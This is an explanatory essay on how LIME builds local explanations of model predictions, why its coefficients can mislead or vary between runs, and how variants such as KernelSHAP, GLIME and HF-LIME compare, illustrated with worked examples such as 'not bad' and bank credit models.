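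The case for the spiral is less clear, because PCA tends to produce an ordered curve from any smooth data. The smoothness is still a finding, since the network had to learn which numbers were close together. To test whether the spiral reflects anything more, an analyst could simulate random embeddings in which similarity falls with the difference between two numbers at the same rate as in the trained network, and count how often a comparable spiral appears. Without that comparison, the best evidence for the spiral is that the network's predictions changed when the researchers altered the spiral's dimensions.

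## How does LIME build an explanation, and what do its coefficients measure?

PCA's results depend on which inputs the analyst chooses. LIME generates its own inputs by altering copies of the one it is explaining, so its results depend on how it alters the copies and how much weight it gives each one.

### The algorithm

Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being positive, and an analyst wants to know which words are responsible. LIME first divides the review into parts a person can understand, in this case words. The explanation will refer only to these words, even if the model uses a different representation, such as a neural network that converts each word into hundreds of numbers.

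LIME then makes perturbed copies of the input by switching off some of its parts. A list of ones and zeros records which parts each copy keeps. If the review has five distinct words and a copy lacks the second and fifth, its list is (1, 0, 1, 1, 0), while the original's list is all ones. The model can't take these lists as input, so LIME converts each one back into an ordinary input, here a shortened review, and records the model's output for it.

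The proximity kernel weights each copy by its distance D from the original. Ribeiro and colleagues use exp(−D²/σ²), where σ is the kernel width. The weight is 1 at distance zero, 0.37 at σ and 0.02 at 2σ.

Finally, LIME looks for the surrogate model g that minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g),

where the sum is over all the copies. Here z is a copy, z′ is its list of ones and zeros, π(z) is its weight and f(z) is the model's output for it. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The surrogate is usually linear, so its prediction is an intercept plus one coefficient for each part that is present.

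In the original paper, the penalty is a strict limit of K parts with non-zero coefficients. Finding the best K parts would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues select K parts with the lasso, a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and sets many to zero. They then refit the coefficients of those parts by weighted least squares. With 5,000 copies, explaining a random forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016. Explaining one prediction of Inception, an image classifier, took about ten minutes.

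When the user doesn't ask for feature selection, the public software fits all the parts by ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The default, λ = 1, has little effect when there are thousands of copies.

### Text, images and tables

The versions of LIME for different kinds of data have different parts and different ways of switching them off.

| | Text | Images | Tables |
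|---|---|---|---|
| One part | A distinct word | A patch of similar pixels | A range of values of one feature |
| Switched off | The word is missing throughout | The patch is grey or one average colour | The value comes from another range |
| Default number of copies | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes the default text version. For each copy, the software picks a random number between one and the number of distinct words, then deletes that many words at random. The distance D is 1 minus the square root of the share of words kept. The default kernel width σ is 0.25, in a version of the kernel that divides D² by 2σ² instead of σ².

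With these settings, a copy missing a fifth of its words has a weight of 0.91, and one missing half has a weight of 0.50. For a long text, the average copy lacks about 30% of its words even after weighting. The "neighbourhood" of a review with 100 distinct words therefore consists largely of copies missing dozens of words.

For images, LIME divides the picture into patches called superpixels. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives the default number as 50. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) tried four segmentation algorithms on biological images and found that the regions LIME selected varied strongly with the algorithm. Those from Quick-Shift, LIME's usual algorithm, matched the regions marked by a human least well. This comparison measures how plausible the explanations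 are, but the model may not use the regions a human would mark.

Superpixels cannot explain some model behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The brown tint covers the whole image, so no set of patches can explain the label.

LIME's version for tables is the most complicated. It divides each numerical feature into four bins, each containing a quarter of the training data (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*). For each feature of each copy, it picks a bin at random and draws a value from within it. The copy's list has a one for each feature whose value falls in the same bin as the original's and a zero for the others.

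The copies therefore come from the whole range of the data. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) notes that they resemble a global neighbourhood more than a local one, and that the proximity weights counterbalance this. With the default width, however, the weights do little to correct it. A copy's weight is exp(−m/(2σ²)), where m is the number of features that have moved to another bin and σ is the width. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width for d features as √(0.75d), whereas Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, give it as 0.75√d. A copy in which every feature has moved has a weight of 0.51 with the first width and 0.41 with the second, whatever the value of d.

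### The phrase "not bad"

Suppose a model scores how positive a text is. It gives "not bad" 0.9, "not" alone 0.4, "bad" alone 0.1 and an empty text 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose LIME uses each of these four versions of the phrase once.

| Words present | Model | Surrogate with equal weights | Surrogate with weights 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.84 |
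| "not" | 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.52 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.22 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.275 | −0.10 |

With equal weights and no penalty, the coefficient for "not" is the average score with the word minus the average score without it, or 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35. The coefficient for "bad" is 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05, and the intercept is 0.275. The surrogate predicts 0.675 for the full phrase instead of 0.9, and it accounts for 38% of the variance in the four scores (R² = 0.38).

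The fit is poor because the words interact. Adding "bad" to an empty text lowers the score by 0.4, while adding it after "not" raises the score by 0.5. A linear surrogate has only one coefficient for "bad", and if the samples are weighted equally, it is the average of these two effects, 0.05. An analyst might conclude that "bad" barely affects the score, although deleting the word would lower it from 0.9 to 0.4.

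The ridge penalty has little effect when there are many copies. A penalty of λ = 1 would halve both coefficients with only four copies, but with 5,000 copies in the same proportions it would change 0.35 only to 0.3497.

If the kernel gives the full phrase a weight of 1, each single word 0.5 and the empty text 0.1, the coefficients rise to 0.62 for "not" and 0.32 for "bad". Each coefficient is now a weighted average of the word's effect in the full phrase (weight 0.8) and its effect on its own (weight 0.2). For "bad", this gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.4) = 0.32. As the kernel narrows further, the coefficients approach 0.8 and 0.5, which are the drops in the score from deleting each word from the full phrase.

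With a narrow kernel, a coefficient measures what a word contributes to this phrase, while with a wide kernel it measures the word's average contribution across many altered phrases.

The weighted R², which counts each error in proportion to the copy's weight, is 0.77. It is higher than 0.38 partly because the error on the empty text now counts for little. The surrogate predicts −0.10 for that text, which is not a possible probability.

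### What the coefficients converge to

LIME generates its copies randomly, so its coefficients vary from run to run, but they converge as the number of copies grows. Garreau and von Luxburg derived the limits for the default tabular version, leaving out the ridge penalty. For each feature, their formula simplifies to the model's weighted average output when that feature is in the original's bin, minus its weighted average output when the feature is in the other bins.

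A feature that the model never uses therefore has the same average in both cases, so its coefficient converges to zero. If a model is the sum of two simpler models, its explanation is also the sum of theirs, so a random forest's explanation is the average of its trees' explanations.

Two inputs whose features all fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random variation. Suppose one income bin runs from 40,000 to 55,000 and a bank's model refuses everyone below 50,000. A rejected applicant with an income of 41,000 and an otherwise identical accepted applicant with 54,000 would get the same coefficients. The surrogate would also predict the same output for both, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

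When LIME explains a prediction about a text, such as a random forest's prediction for a restaurant review, the parts are words and need no bins. Mardaoui and Garreau studied models that receive a text as TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in that text but rare in others. If such a model is linear, LIME's coefficient for a word is roughly proportional to the word's weight in the model multiplied by its TF-IDF value. For simple decision trees, LIME gives large coefficients to the words that determine the prediction.

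*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that for smooth models, the coefficient of a superpixel resembles the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels. To calculate a pixel's integrated gradient, an analyst moves gradually from a reference image to the real one and adds up how much the changes in that pixel affect the output along the way. For a linear model, the integrated gradient is the pixel's weight multiplied by the difference between its real value and its reference value.

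These results describe the limit of many copies, and the proofs require far more copies than anyone could use. The bound for text contains the factor exp(10/σ²), which is exp(160), or about 10⁶⁹, at the default width. *GLIME* (2023) gives a similar bound for copies in which each part is on or off with equal probability, and its factor of exp(4/σ²) also grows steeply as the width shrinks. The bounds are sufficient but not necessary. In Garreau and von Luxburg's tests on linear models with 10 and 20 features, 5,000 copies gave results close to the theory.

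### When an important feature gets a coefficient near zero

The coefficient for "bad" was close to zero because opposite effects cancelled out. The tabular version of LIME can also hide a feature of a linear model, even though a linear model has no interactions.

The bank's linear model from the first section adds 0.04 to the score for each thousand of income. Suppose the average incomes in the four bins are 20,000, 35,000, 45,000 and 80,000. According to the limit formula, the coefficient for income is 0.04 times the difference, in thousands, between the average for the applicant's own bin and the average of the other three.

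| Applicant's income bin | Own average | Average of the other bins | LIME coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20,000 | 53,333 | −1.33 |
| Second | 35,000 | 48,333 | −0.53 |
| Third | 45,000 | 45,000 | 0 |
| Fourth | 80,000 | 33,333 | 1.87 |

The model treats income the same way for everybody, and a higher income always helps. But LIME would report that income doesn't matter for applicants in the third bin, and the coefficient is negative for those in the second. This happens because the coefficient measures how the applicant's income range compares with the other ranges. It doesn't measure how much a pay rise would change the score.

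Garreau and von Luxburg produced a more extreme case by using LIME to explain a linear model of ten features, each spread evenly between −10 and 10, at an input near the middle of every range. With four bins per feature, the coefficients were clearly different from zero, but with five, the input fell in the central bin of every feature and all ten coefficients were close to zero. Changing the kernel width would not have helped, because it cancels out of the limit formula for linear models.

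Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, did find that the kernel width could hide a feature in a simplified version of LIME, which measures the distance between the actual feature values instead of counting bins. The model being explained was 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other features that it did not use. With a width of 1, the average coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, even though the two features have equally strong effects. With a width of 0.53, the second feature's coefficient fell to zero while the first's remained clearly nonzero.

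In images, a coefficient can be zero because switching the superpixel off doesn't change the picture. If the software replaces each superpixel with its own average colour, a patch of perfectly uniform blue sky looks the same on and off, so its coefficient will be zero even if the model relies on the sky.

A coefficient near zero is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores a feature. An analyst can check by changing only that feature and seeing whether the model's output changes. For tabular data, she can also rerun LIME with a different number of bins.

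### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses almost the same regression as LIME to calculate Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley devised these values in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. When they are used to explain a model's output, the participants are the features, and the proceeds are the difference between the model's output for the full input and its output when every feature is absent.

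A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output from adding the word to the text, across every possible order of adding the words. In the example, adding "not" first changes the score from 0.5 to 0.4, and adding it second changes the score from 0.1 to 0.9. Its Shapley value is the average of −0.1 and 0.8, or 0.35. The value for "bad" is the average of −0.4 and 0.5, or 0.05.

These match LIME's coefficients with equal weights, but only because there are two words. With three or more, the two methods generally differ. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, list KernelSHAP, exact Shapley values and certain weighted linear regressions as ways of computing the same quantity. The weights have to be the right ones. For a copy with k of d parts present, KernelSHAP uses

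(d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)],

where C(d, k) is the number of ways of choosing k parts from d. The weight is infinite for the full input and the empty one, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly on both. In the example, its prediction for "not bad" is 0.5 + 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.9. The price is a larger error on the single words. It predicts 0.85 for "not" and 0.55 for "bad", compared with true scores of 0.4 and 0.1.

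When an input has ten parts, KernelSHAP gives a weight of 0.1 to a copy that has lost either one part or nine, and about 0.0014 to a copy that has lost five. The default text version of LIME gives a weight of 0.98 to a copy that has lost one word in ten and 0.02 to a copy that has lost nine in ten. KernelSHAP's weights therefore do not measure closeness to the original input. Garreau and von Luxburg also note that KernelSHAP, unlike LIME, does not put numerical features into bins.

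Shapley values always add up to the difference between the two outputs, so they suit an analyst who needs to divide a score among its causes. LIME's coefficients may not add up to that difference, but the analyst can control how much the distant copies count by setting the kernel width. Neither method can express the interaction between "not" and "bad" in "not bad" with one number per word.

### What counts as local

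Researchers disagree about how wide the kernel should be. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths for tabular data and consider the default satisfactory. They found that coefficients could change sign at small widths. In a nonlinear model of wine data, one feature's coefficient was negative at some widths and positive at others. Shrestha and colleagues argue that the default is too large to be truly local. For text, Mardaoui and Garreau think the default is unsatisfactory in many respects, but they know of no principled way to choose a better one. In one review, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2.

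Making the kernel very narrow does not solve the problem in practice. Garreau and von Luxburg report that all the coefficients fall to zero as the width approaches zero. The ridge penalty probably causes this, since their formula for linear models does not depend on the width. When nearly every altered copy has a weight close to zero, even a penalty of λ = 1 is large by comparison.

A wide kernel can make LIME's explanation reflect model behaviour that is irrelevant to the input. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, study models that follow different linear rules in different regions. In their example, the model uses features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is zero or less, and features 3 and 4 otherwise. They prove that even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact, Shapley values can give credit to features 3 and 4 for an input in the first region, where these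 features have no effect. They report that LIME has the same problem.

The limit formula for tabular LIME shows why. Suppose a bank's model uses only income for applicants who have been at their address for less than the median time of four years, and only debt for everyone else. For a man who has been at his address for two years, changing his debt alone can't affect his score. But LIME also changes his time at the address, and just under half of the copies, by weight, have four years or more. His debt therefore gets just under half the coefficient it would have in a model that used debt for everyone.

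LIME gives a coefficient of zero to a feature that the model never uses, but debt matters to this model in other regions, so this result is consistent with the earlier one about unused features. Whether the man's coefficient is wrong depends on what "local" means. If he asks which single changes to his application would alter the decision, including debt is misleading. If a developer asks what matters for applicants who differ from him in several ways at once, debt belongs in the explanation.

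Amoukou and Brunel take the first view. They propose dividing the inputs into regions where the features have similar importance, then measuring how much worse predictions become within a region when a model lacks a given feature. The boundaries of the neighbourhood then depend on the model instead of on a fixed kernel. The analyst still has to choose how to form the regions, and a neural network with piecewise linear units may have very many of them.

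Sarpong and Commey argue that every method of this kind makes assumptions, and they ask researchers to report the distribution of the perturbations along with the results. This seems the most practical answer, because a coefficient of −0.2 for debt has no clear meaning until the reader knows which other features LIME changed at the same time, and by how much.

### Nonlinear surrogates

If a linear surrogate can't represent an interaction, an analyst can use a more flexible one. For the two-word phrase, the formula

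0.5 − 0.1 × not − 0.4 × bad + 0.9 × not × bad

reproduces all four scores exactly, where each word is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The last term is the interaction. The perfect fit makes the explanation harder to summarise, because "bad" now lowers the score on its own and raises it after "not".

Shrestha and colleagues fit the surrogate with multivariate adaptive regression splines, which use straight-line segments that join at bends, along with products of such segments for interactions. They also draw copies directly from a ball around the input, rather than from the whole range of the data with less weight on distant ones. They call the combination HF-LIME.

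They compared HF-LIME with standard LIME and LEMON, an earlier method that samples from a ball but keeps a linear surrogate. For a random forest trained on data about 13 properties of wines, with the default kernel width, the typical error in the predicted probability was 0.376 for LIME, 0.124 for LEMON and 0.065 for HF-LIME. Across all tests, LEMON reduced LIME's error by 47% on average and HF-LIME by 65%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the sampling rather than the nonlinear surrogate.

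The test also favoured the two newer methods, LEMON and HF-LIME, because Shrestha and colleagues measured errors on points drawn from the same kind of ball that these methods had used for fitting. Comparing errors across kernel widths also needs care, because a model's output usually varies little in the small region that a narrow kernel covers, so even a poor surrogate can have a small error there. With a width of 0.1, all three errors for the random forest were at most 0.041.

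Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) use a decision tree as the surrogate in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*. A tree can represent "not bad" by checking for "not" and then for "bad". Ordinary trees have abrupt boundaries, so the researchers first fit an ordinary tree to the copies, then convert it into a small neural network with gradual boundaries and train the network further to match the model. They report better fidelity than traditional surrogates on several tabular datasets, though with more computation.

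A flexible surrogate can fit distant copies accurately and still describe behaviour that is irrelevant to the input, so better fidelity does not determine what counts as local. A flexible surrogate also has more values to estimate from the same copies. A sensible compromise is to start with the linear fit, check its R², and add interactions only when the R² is low.

### Explaining parts of a language model's prompt

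The same fit can show which parts of a prompt, such as sentences, documents from a search engine or worked examples, affect a language model's answer. The analyst saves the model's answer to the full prompt. She then deletes random combinations of parts and, for each shortened prompt, measures the probability the model assigns to the saved answer. Finally, she fits a linear surrogate to these measurements.

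An answer usually contains many tokens, and its probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. This product is tiny for a long answer, so it is easier to add the logarithms of the token probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, the analyst can use the log-odds between the two answers. If the model's provider does not share probabilities, she can ask the question several times for each shortened prompt and count how often the answer appears, although this requires more queries and adds noise.

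The model must process a whole prompt for each copy, so 5,000 copies may take too much compute. Dividing the prompt into larger parts reduces the number of copies needed. With ten documents as the parts, there are only 1,024 possible combinations, and the linear fit estimates only 11 values, including the intercept. The lasso helps when there are more parts but only a few are likely to matter.

Prompts often repeat information, and this changes which kernel width is most useful. Suppose two documents in a prompt both say that a museum closes at six. The model gives the answer "six" a probability of 0.9 with either document or both, and 0.1 with neither. Deleting one document at a time, as Chlenski and colleagues did with sentences, leaves the probability at 0.9, so both documents appear irrelevant. A very narrow kernel gives the same result.

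With equal weights, each document gets a coefficient of 0.4, because the average probability is 0.9 with the document and 0.5 without it. With the weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 from the earlier example, each coefficient is only 0.16. Showing the full effect therefore takes a wide kernel here, whereas "not bad" needed a narrow one. An analyst who doesn't know whether the parts of a prompt modify or repeat one another can fit the surrogate to the same outputs at several widths without querying the model again.

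The coefficients apply only to the saved answer. If removing a document makes the model write "18:00" instead of "six", the probability of the saved answer falls even though the meaning is the same. The document may then get a large coefficient for affecting the wording, so the analyst should also read some of the model's answers to the shortened prompts.

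## Why can LIME explain the same prediction in different ways?

If a bank rejects a man's application, he might ask twice for an explanation and get two different lists of reasons, even though the application and the model are the same. Some of this variation is random because LIME generates new altered copies of the application on every run. Knab and colleagues also attribute instability to small changes in the input and to the way LIME alters it, and they point out that users can't tell whether the method or the model is responsible. The remedy depends on the cause. Generating more copies reduces random variation, for example, but doesn't help if the copies describe applicants who could never exist.

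### Variation between runs

*GLIME* compares two LIME runs on the same photograph and classifier, each with 16,384 copies and a kernel width of 0.25. The runs had a Jaccard index of 0.38. This index measures agreement between two lists by dividing the number of items they share by the number of distinct items across both. For example, two lists of five features with three in common have an index of 3/7, or 0.43.

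The researchers then ran LIME ten times on each of 100 ImageNet photographs and compared the 20 highest-ranked superpixels. Even with more than 2,000 copies per run, the average index was only about 0.4, so two runs shared about 11 of the 20. If an image has 50 superpixels, two random lists of 20 would share about eight.

*GLIME* attributes this instability to the kernel and the ridge penalty. In its formula for LIME, each superpixel is on or off with equal probability, and a copy with m superpixels off has a weight of exp(−m/σ²), which is exp(−16m) at a kernel width σ of 0.25. With 20 superpixels, a typical copy has ten off and a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a copy with only one off, which is very rare, has a weight of about 10⁻⁷.

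Among 2,000 copies, the one closest to the original most often lacks three superpixels. There are 1,140 ways to choose three from 20, so another run will probably draw a different three. Each additional missing superpixel divides a copy's weight by almost nine million, so one or two chance draws can determine the whole ranking.

Tiny weights can also let the ridge penalty shrink the coefficients almost to zero. Suppose the copies' weights add up to W, the copies with a given superpixel on carry half of that weight, and superpixels are switched on or off independently. The penalty then multiplies that superpixel's coefficient by W/(W + 4λ). With λ = 1 and W = 0.04, this factor is about 0.01, so a coefficient of 0.35 would shrink to about 0.0035. The surrogate then predicts nearly the same output for every copy. In the experiments, LIME's R² was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5.

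To test this account, the researchers removed the kernel weights, which made LIME clearly more stable at small widths. Removing the penalty helped only a little, so the tiny weights seem to cause most of the instability. At widths of 1 and 5, neither change made much difference.

LIME's explanation depends on how the software measures distance. In the default text version, even copies missing half their words keep a substantial weight at the same kernel width, so the penalty for distance has little effect. An analyst therefore needs to know the distance measure as well as the kernel width.

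### Drawing copies closer to the original

GLIME, the method the paper proposes, builds the weights into the sampling. It draws close copies more often and counts all copies equally, instead of drawing distant copies and giving them almost no weight. One version, GLIME-Binomial, keeps each superpixel on with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)), which is 73% at a width σ of 1 and 98% at a width of 0.5. It converges to the same coefficients as LIME with far fewer copies. The paper reports stable explanations from 200 to 400 copies at a width of 0.25.

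That last result is weaker than it looks, because at a width of 0.25 the formula switches off a superpixel only about once in nine million draws. If the experiment followed the formula exactly, fewer than one in 400 runs would contain any altered copy of a 50-superpixel image, even with 400 copies per run. Identical copies always produce the same explanation, but they provide no information about the image. GLIME also needed fewer copies than LIME at a width of 0.5, and that comparison is more convincing because the average copy of such an image would lack about one superpixel.

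Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds a little random noise to the image instead of replacing whole patches. It scored 0.95 in the two-run comparison. However, it measures how the output responds to slight changes in the pixels, which may differ from the effect of replacing a whole patch.

### Measuring stability and uncertainty

An analyst can detect random variation by running LIME several times. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposed two scores for comparing the runs. The Variables Stability Index is the share of selected features that two runs have in common, averaged over all pairs of runs (45 pairs for ten runs). If each run selects seven features and two runs share six, that pair scores 86%.

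The Coefficients Stability Index compares the sizes of the coefficients across runs. For each feature, the analyst calculates a 95% confidence interval for its coefficient in every run that selected it, then finds the share of interval pairs that overlap. The index is the average of these shares over the features.

Visani and colleagues tested the indices on a credit model trained with data from Italian financial institutions. They ran LIME ten times on one applicant whom the model had correctly classified as a good payer. With well-chosen settings, both indices were high, and the main reasons in the explanation were the applicant's credit bureau score and lack of recent unpaid instalments. With a poorly chosen kernel width and penalty, the explanation changed from run to run, and the indices detected this. Each check took less than 12 seconds on a laptop.

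A low score on the second index suggests that the intervals are too narrow, because two correct 95% intervals from independent runs should overlap more than 99% of the time. This can happen because the formula assumes that the surrogate's errors are independent and equally variable. A high score may simply mean that the intervals are wide. With 50 copies instead of 5,000, they would be about ten times wider and would overlap easily, so analysts should report the widths too.

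Other methods try to reduce the variation or estimate its size. S-LIME, by Zhou, Hooker and Wang, adds copies until a statistical test indicates that the explanation is stable. *OptiLIME* (2020) uses the two indices and R² to find the most stable setting that still gives a relevant local explanation. *Green LIME* (2025) applies design of experiments, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing which measurements to take. BayesLIME, from *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020), models the uncertainty in each coefficient.

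These methods address uncertainty about the surrogate's coefficients, but a precise coefficient can still mislead. In the "not bad" example with equal weights, more copies would narrow the interval for "bad" around 0.05, even though deleting the word from the phrase would lower the score by 0.5.

### Small changes to the input

Two nearly identical applicants can also get different explanations. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) measured this by dividing the distance between two explanations by the distance between the two inputs. If the coefficients change from (0.4, −0.2) to (0.1, 0.1) when the input moves by 0.1, the ratio is 0.42/0.1, or 4.2. For each input, they searched nearby points for the largest ratio.

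In a simple example with two features, explanations of a linear model were stable, while those of a small neural network changed considerably between neighbouring points. In a test on a classifier of handwritten digits, adding a little noise to an image barely changed the predicted probability but sometimes changed LIME's explanation greatly. LIME was the most affected of the methods tested on digits, which the researchers attribute to its use of superpixels.

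LIME's true worst-case ratio could be higher, because its running time limited the search to 40 evaluations per input, compared with 200 for the faster methods. But the measured ratio can also include random variation between runs. If two runs on the same input differ by 0.02, comparing inputs 0.01 apart could give a ratio of 2 even when the change in input has no effect. Averaging the coefficients over repeated runs on each input would help separate this variation from the effect of changing the input.

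Some jumps come from LIME's design. In the earlier example of a linear model with four income bins, the coefficient for income was 0 in the third bin and 1.87 in the fourth. A tiny rise in income can move an applicant from the third bin to the fourth and change the explanation, even though the model treats income the same way in both.

Other jumps are correct. The earlier model switches from income to debt at four years, so applicants with 3.9 and 4.1 years at their address might get the same score for different reasons, and a faithful explanation should show this. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that a developer looking for faults may want to see such changes, but argue that explanations should be more stable when the aim is to understand the subject the model was trained on. A bank explaining one decision would be wrong to hide a real change in the model's rule.

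### The analyst's settings

Earlier results showed that the kernel width can change a coefficient's sign and that the segmentation algorithm changes which image regions LIME selects. *GLIME* finds that the explanation also depends on what replaces a missing superpixel. It mentions black, a blurred patch and the patch's average value as common choices.

LIME's coefficient for an image patch can depend on what LIME replaces the patch with. Suppose a linear model multiplies the brightness of one uniform patch by 2, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the patch has a brightness of 0.6. If LIME replaces the patch with black, its coefficient is 2 × (0.6 − 0), or 1.2. If LIME replaces it with white, the coefficient is 2 × (0.6 − 1), or −0.8. Each coefficient is correct for the comparison LIME made, but an analyst who reports only the sign could say that the patch raised the prediction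 in the first case and lowered it in the second.

Having many features can also make an explanation less useful. Visani and colleagues trained a credit model on 100 variables and found that LIME gave almost all of them similar importance. They explain that distances become more alike as variables are added, so the kernel gives near and far copies similar weights. They kept only 20 features for their main test.

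In *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement* (2026), Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene used LIME to explain four classifiers that detect attacks in network traffic. They combined three surrogates with five probability distributions for generating values. Tree-based surrogates reached an R² of almost 1 with some distributions, much better than the usual linear surrogate. The choice of distribution also affected how consistently the same features appeared in the explanations.

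A large enough decision tree can reproduce the model's predictions on every copy it was fitted to, so R² is convincing only if the analyst calculates it on new copies. Even then, a surrogate can fit one distribution well and another badly. The distribution helps define what LIME explains, and an analyst should choose it before seeing which explanation looks best.

### Copies unlike any real input

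Visani and colleagues describe a version of LIME that generates samples by drawing each feature independently from a normal distribution fitted to the data, which removes any correlation between features. Suppose income and debt are standardised to a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of 0.9 among real applicants. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of 0.45 among real applicants but 1.41 among the samples. If the values follow normal distributions, about 34% of the samples have a larger difference, in either direction, than 99.7% of real applicants.

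The same problem affects images with many grey patches and texts with many missing words. These copies may be out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. The model still returns an output for each one, and LIME includes that output in the fit.

In the earlier home ownership example, the bank's records contained only high-income homeowners and low-income tenants. Two networks trained on such records could agree on every real applicant but disagree about low-income homeowners and high-income tenants.

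| Applicant | In the records? | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, homeowner | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Low income, tenant | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| High income, tenant | No | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Low income, homeowner | No | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With equal weights, LIME gives network A a coefficient of 0.70 for income and 0.10 for home ownership. For network B, the coefficients are reversed. These coefficients reflect a real difference between the networks, which would matter if a tenant with a high income applied. But the records gave no reason to prefer either network's answers for the missing combinations. The difference could come entirely from the networks' random starting weights, and retraining could reverse the explanation without changing the prediction for anyone in the records.

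Researchers have even built a biased model for which LIME reported harmless features.

Several variants of LIME use more realistic examples. DLIME selects real examples similar to the input from the training data. This also removes the random sampling, but Visani and colleagues warn that the surrogate may fit badly where there are few examples. CALIME estimates how features affect one another and uses those relationships to generate copies of the input.

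Realistic copies make the effects of correlated features harder to separate. In a linear regression with two features, a correlation of r multiplies the variance of each coefficient by 1/(1 − r²), all else being equal. When r is 0.9, the variance is 5.3 times as large. An analyst may therefore have to choose between unrealistic copies that separate the effects of income and debt and realistic ones that leave those effects uncertain.

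### Stable explanations with a poor fit

Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested both fidelity and stability in *ABLE*. They trained three kinds of neural network on each of six datasets and explained 100 test inputs per dataset. To measure stability, they added slight noise to each input and used the Jaccard index to compare the five most important features before and after. They repeated the tests with ten random seeds.

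| Method | Average fidelity (R²) | Average stability (Jaccard index) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 |
| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.903 |
| CALIME | 0.612 | 0.435 |
| ABLE, most accurate version | 0.906 | 0.915 |

GLIME was slightly more stable than LIME but fitted no better on average, as expected of a method that reaches the same coefficients with less random variation. CALIME fitted better but was much less stable, possibly because its copies keep the correlations between features.

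The clearest mismatch came from one network trained on credit data. LIME gave the same five features before and after the noise, for a perfect stability score of 1.000, but its surrogate had an R² of only 0.385, so it missed most of the variation in the network's output. The stability score doesn't measure accuracy, and a program that always listed the first five columns of the table would also score 1.000.

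The stability scores depend partly on the number of features. One dataset, on cars, has only six features, so any two lists of five share at least four and score at least 0.67. CALIME scored between 0.77 and 0.90 on this dataset, but never above 0.63 on the other five datasets.

ABLE, the researchers' own method, changes nearby copies of the input until the model's classification flips, then changes them again until it flips back. It fits a surrogate to the resulting pairs, which lie close to the boundary between the two decisions. Its fidelity scores are high but hard to compare with those of the other methods, because the researchers tested each method on points from its own neighbourhood. The most accurate version also needs access to the network's gradients, which LIME does not need. A version that only queries the model had an average fidelity of 0.831.

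### Disagreement between explanation methods

Even when LIME gives a consistent explanation, another method may give a different one. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared mainly about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Almost all thought the sizes of the feature scores could not be compared between methods.

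The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. Suppose one method ranks debt first with a negative sign, then income and years at the address, both positive. A second method ranks income first with a positive sign, then debt and years at the address, both negative.

| Measure | What it compares | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | The top features | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | The top features and their positions | 1/3 |
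| Sign agreement | The top features and their signs | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | The top features, positions and signs | 0/3 |
| Rank correlation | The overall order of chosen features | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Which of each pair is more important | 2/3 |

The same two explanations can therefore agree completely on one measure and not at all on another. Krishna and colleagues used all six measures to compare LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input value. They increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, so random sampling is unlikely to account for most of the disagreement.

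For a network trained on news texts, most pairs of methods had rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. The methods disagreed less on the COMPAS data, which have only seven features. The comparison there used the top five features, and any two such lists must share at least three, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6. Even so, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders.

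On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a feature agreement of 0.95 and a signed rank agreement of 0.82. This doesn't independently confirm either explanation, because both methods fit a linear surrogate to images with missing superpixels, and unusual model behaviour on those images could mislead both in the same way.

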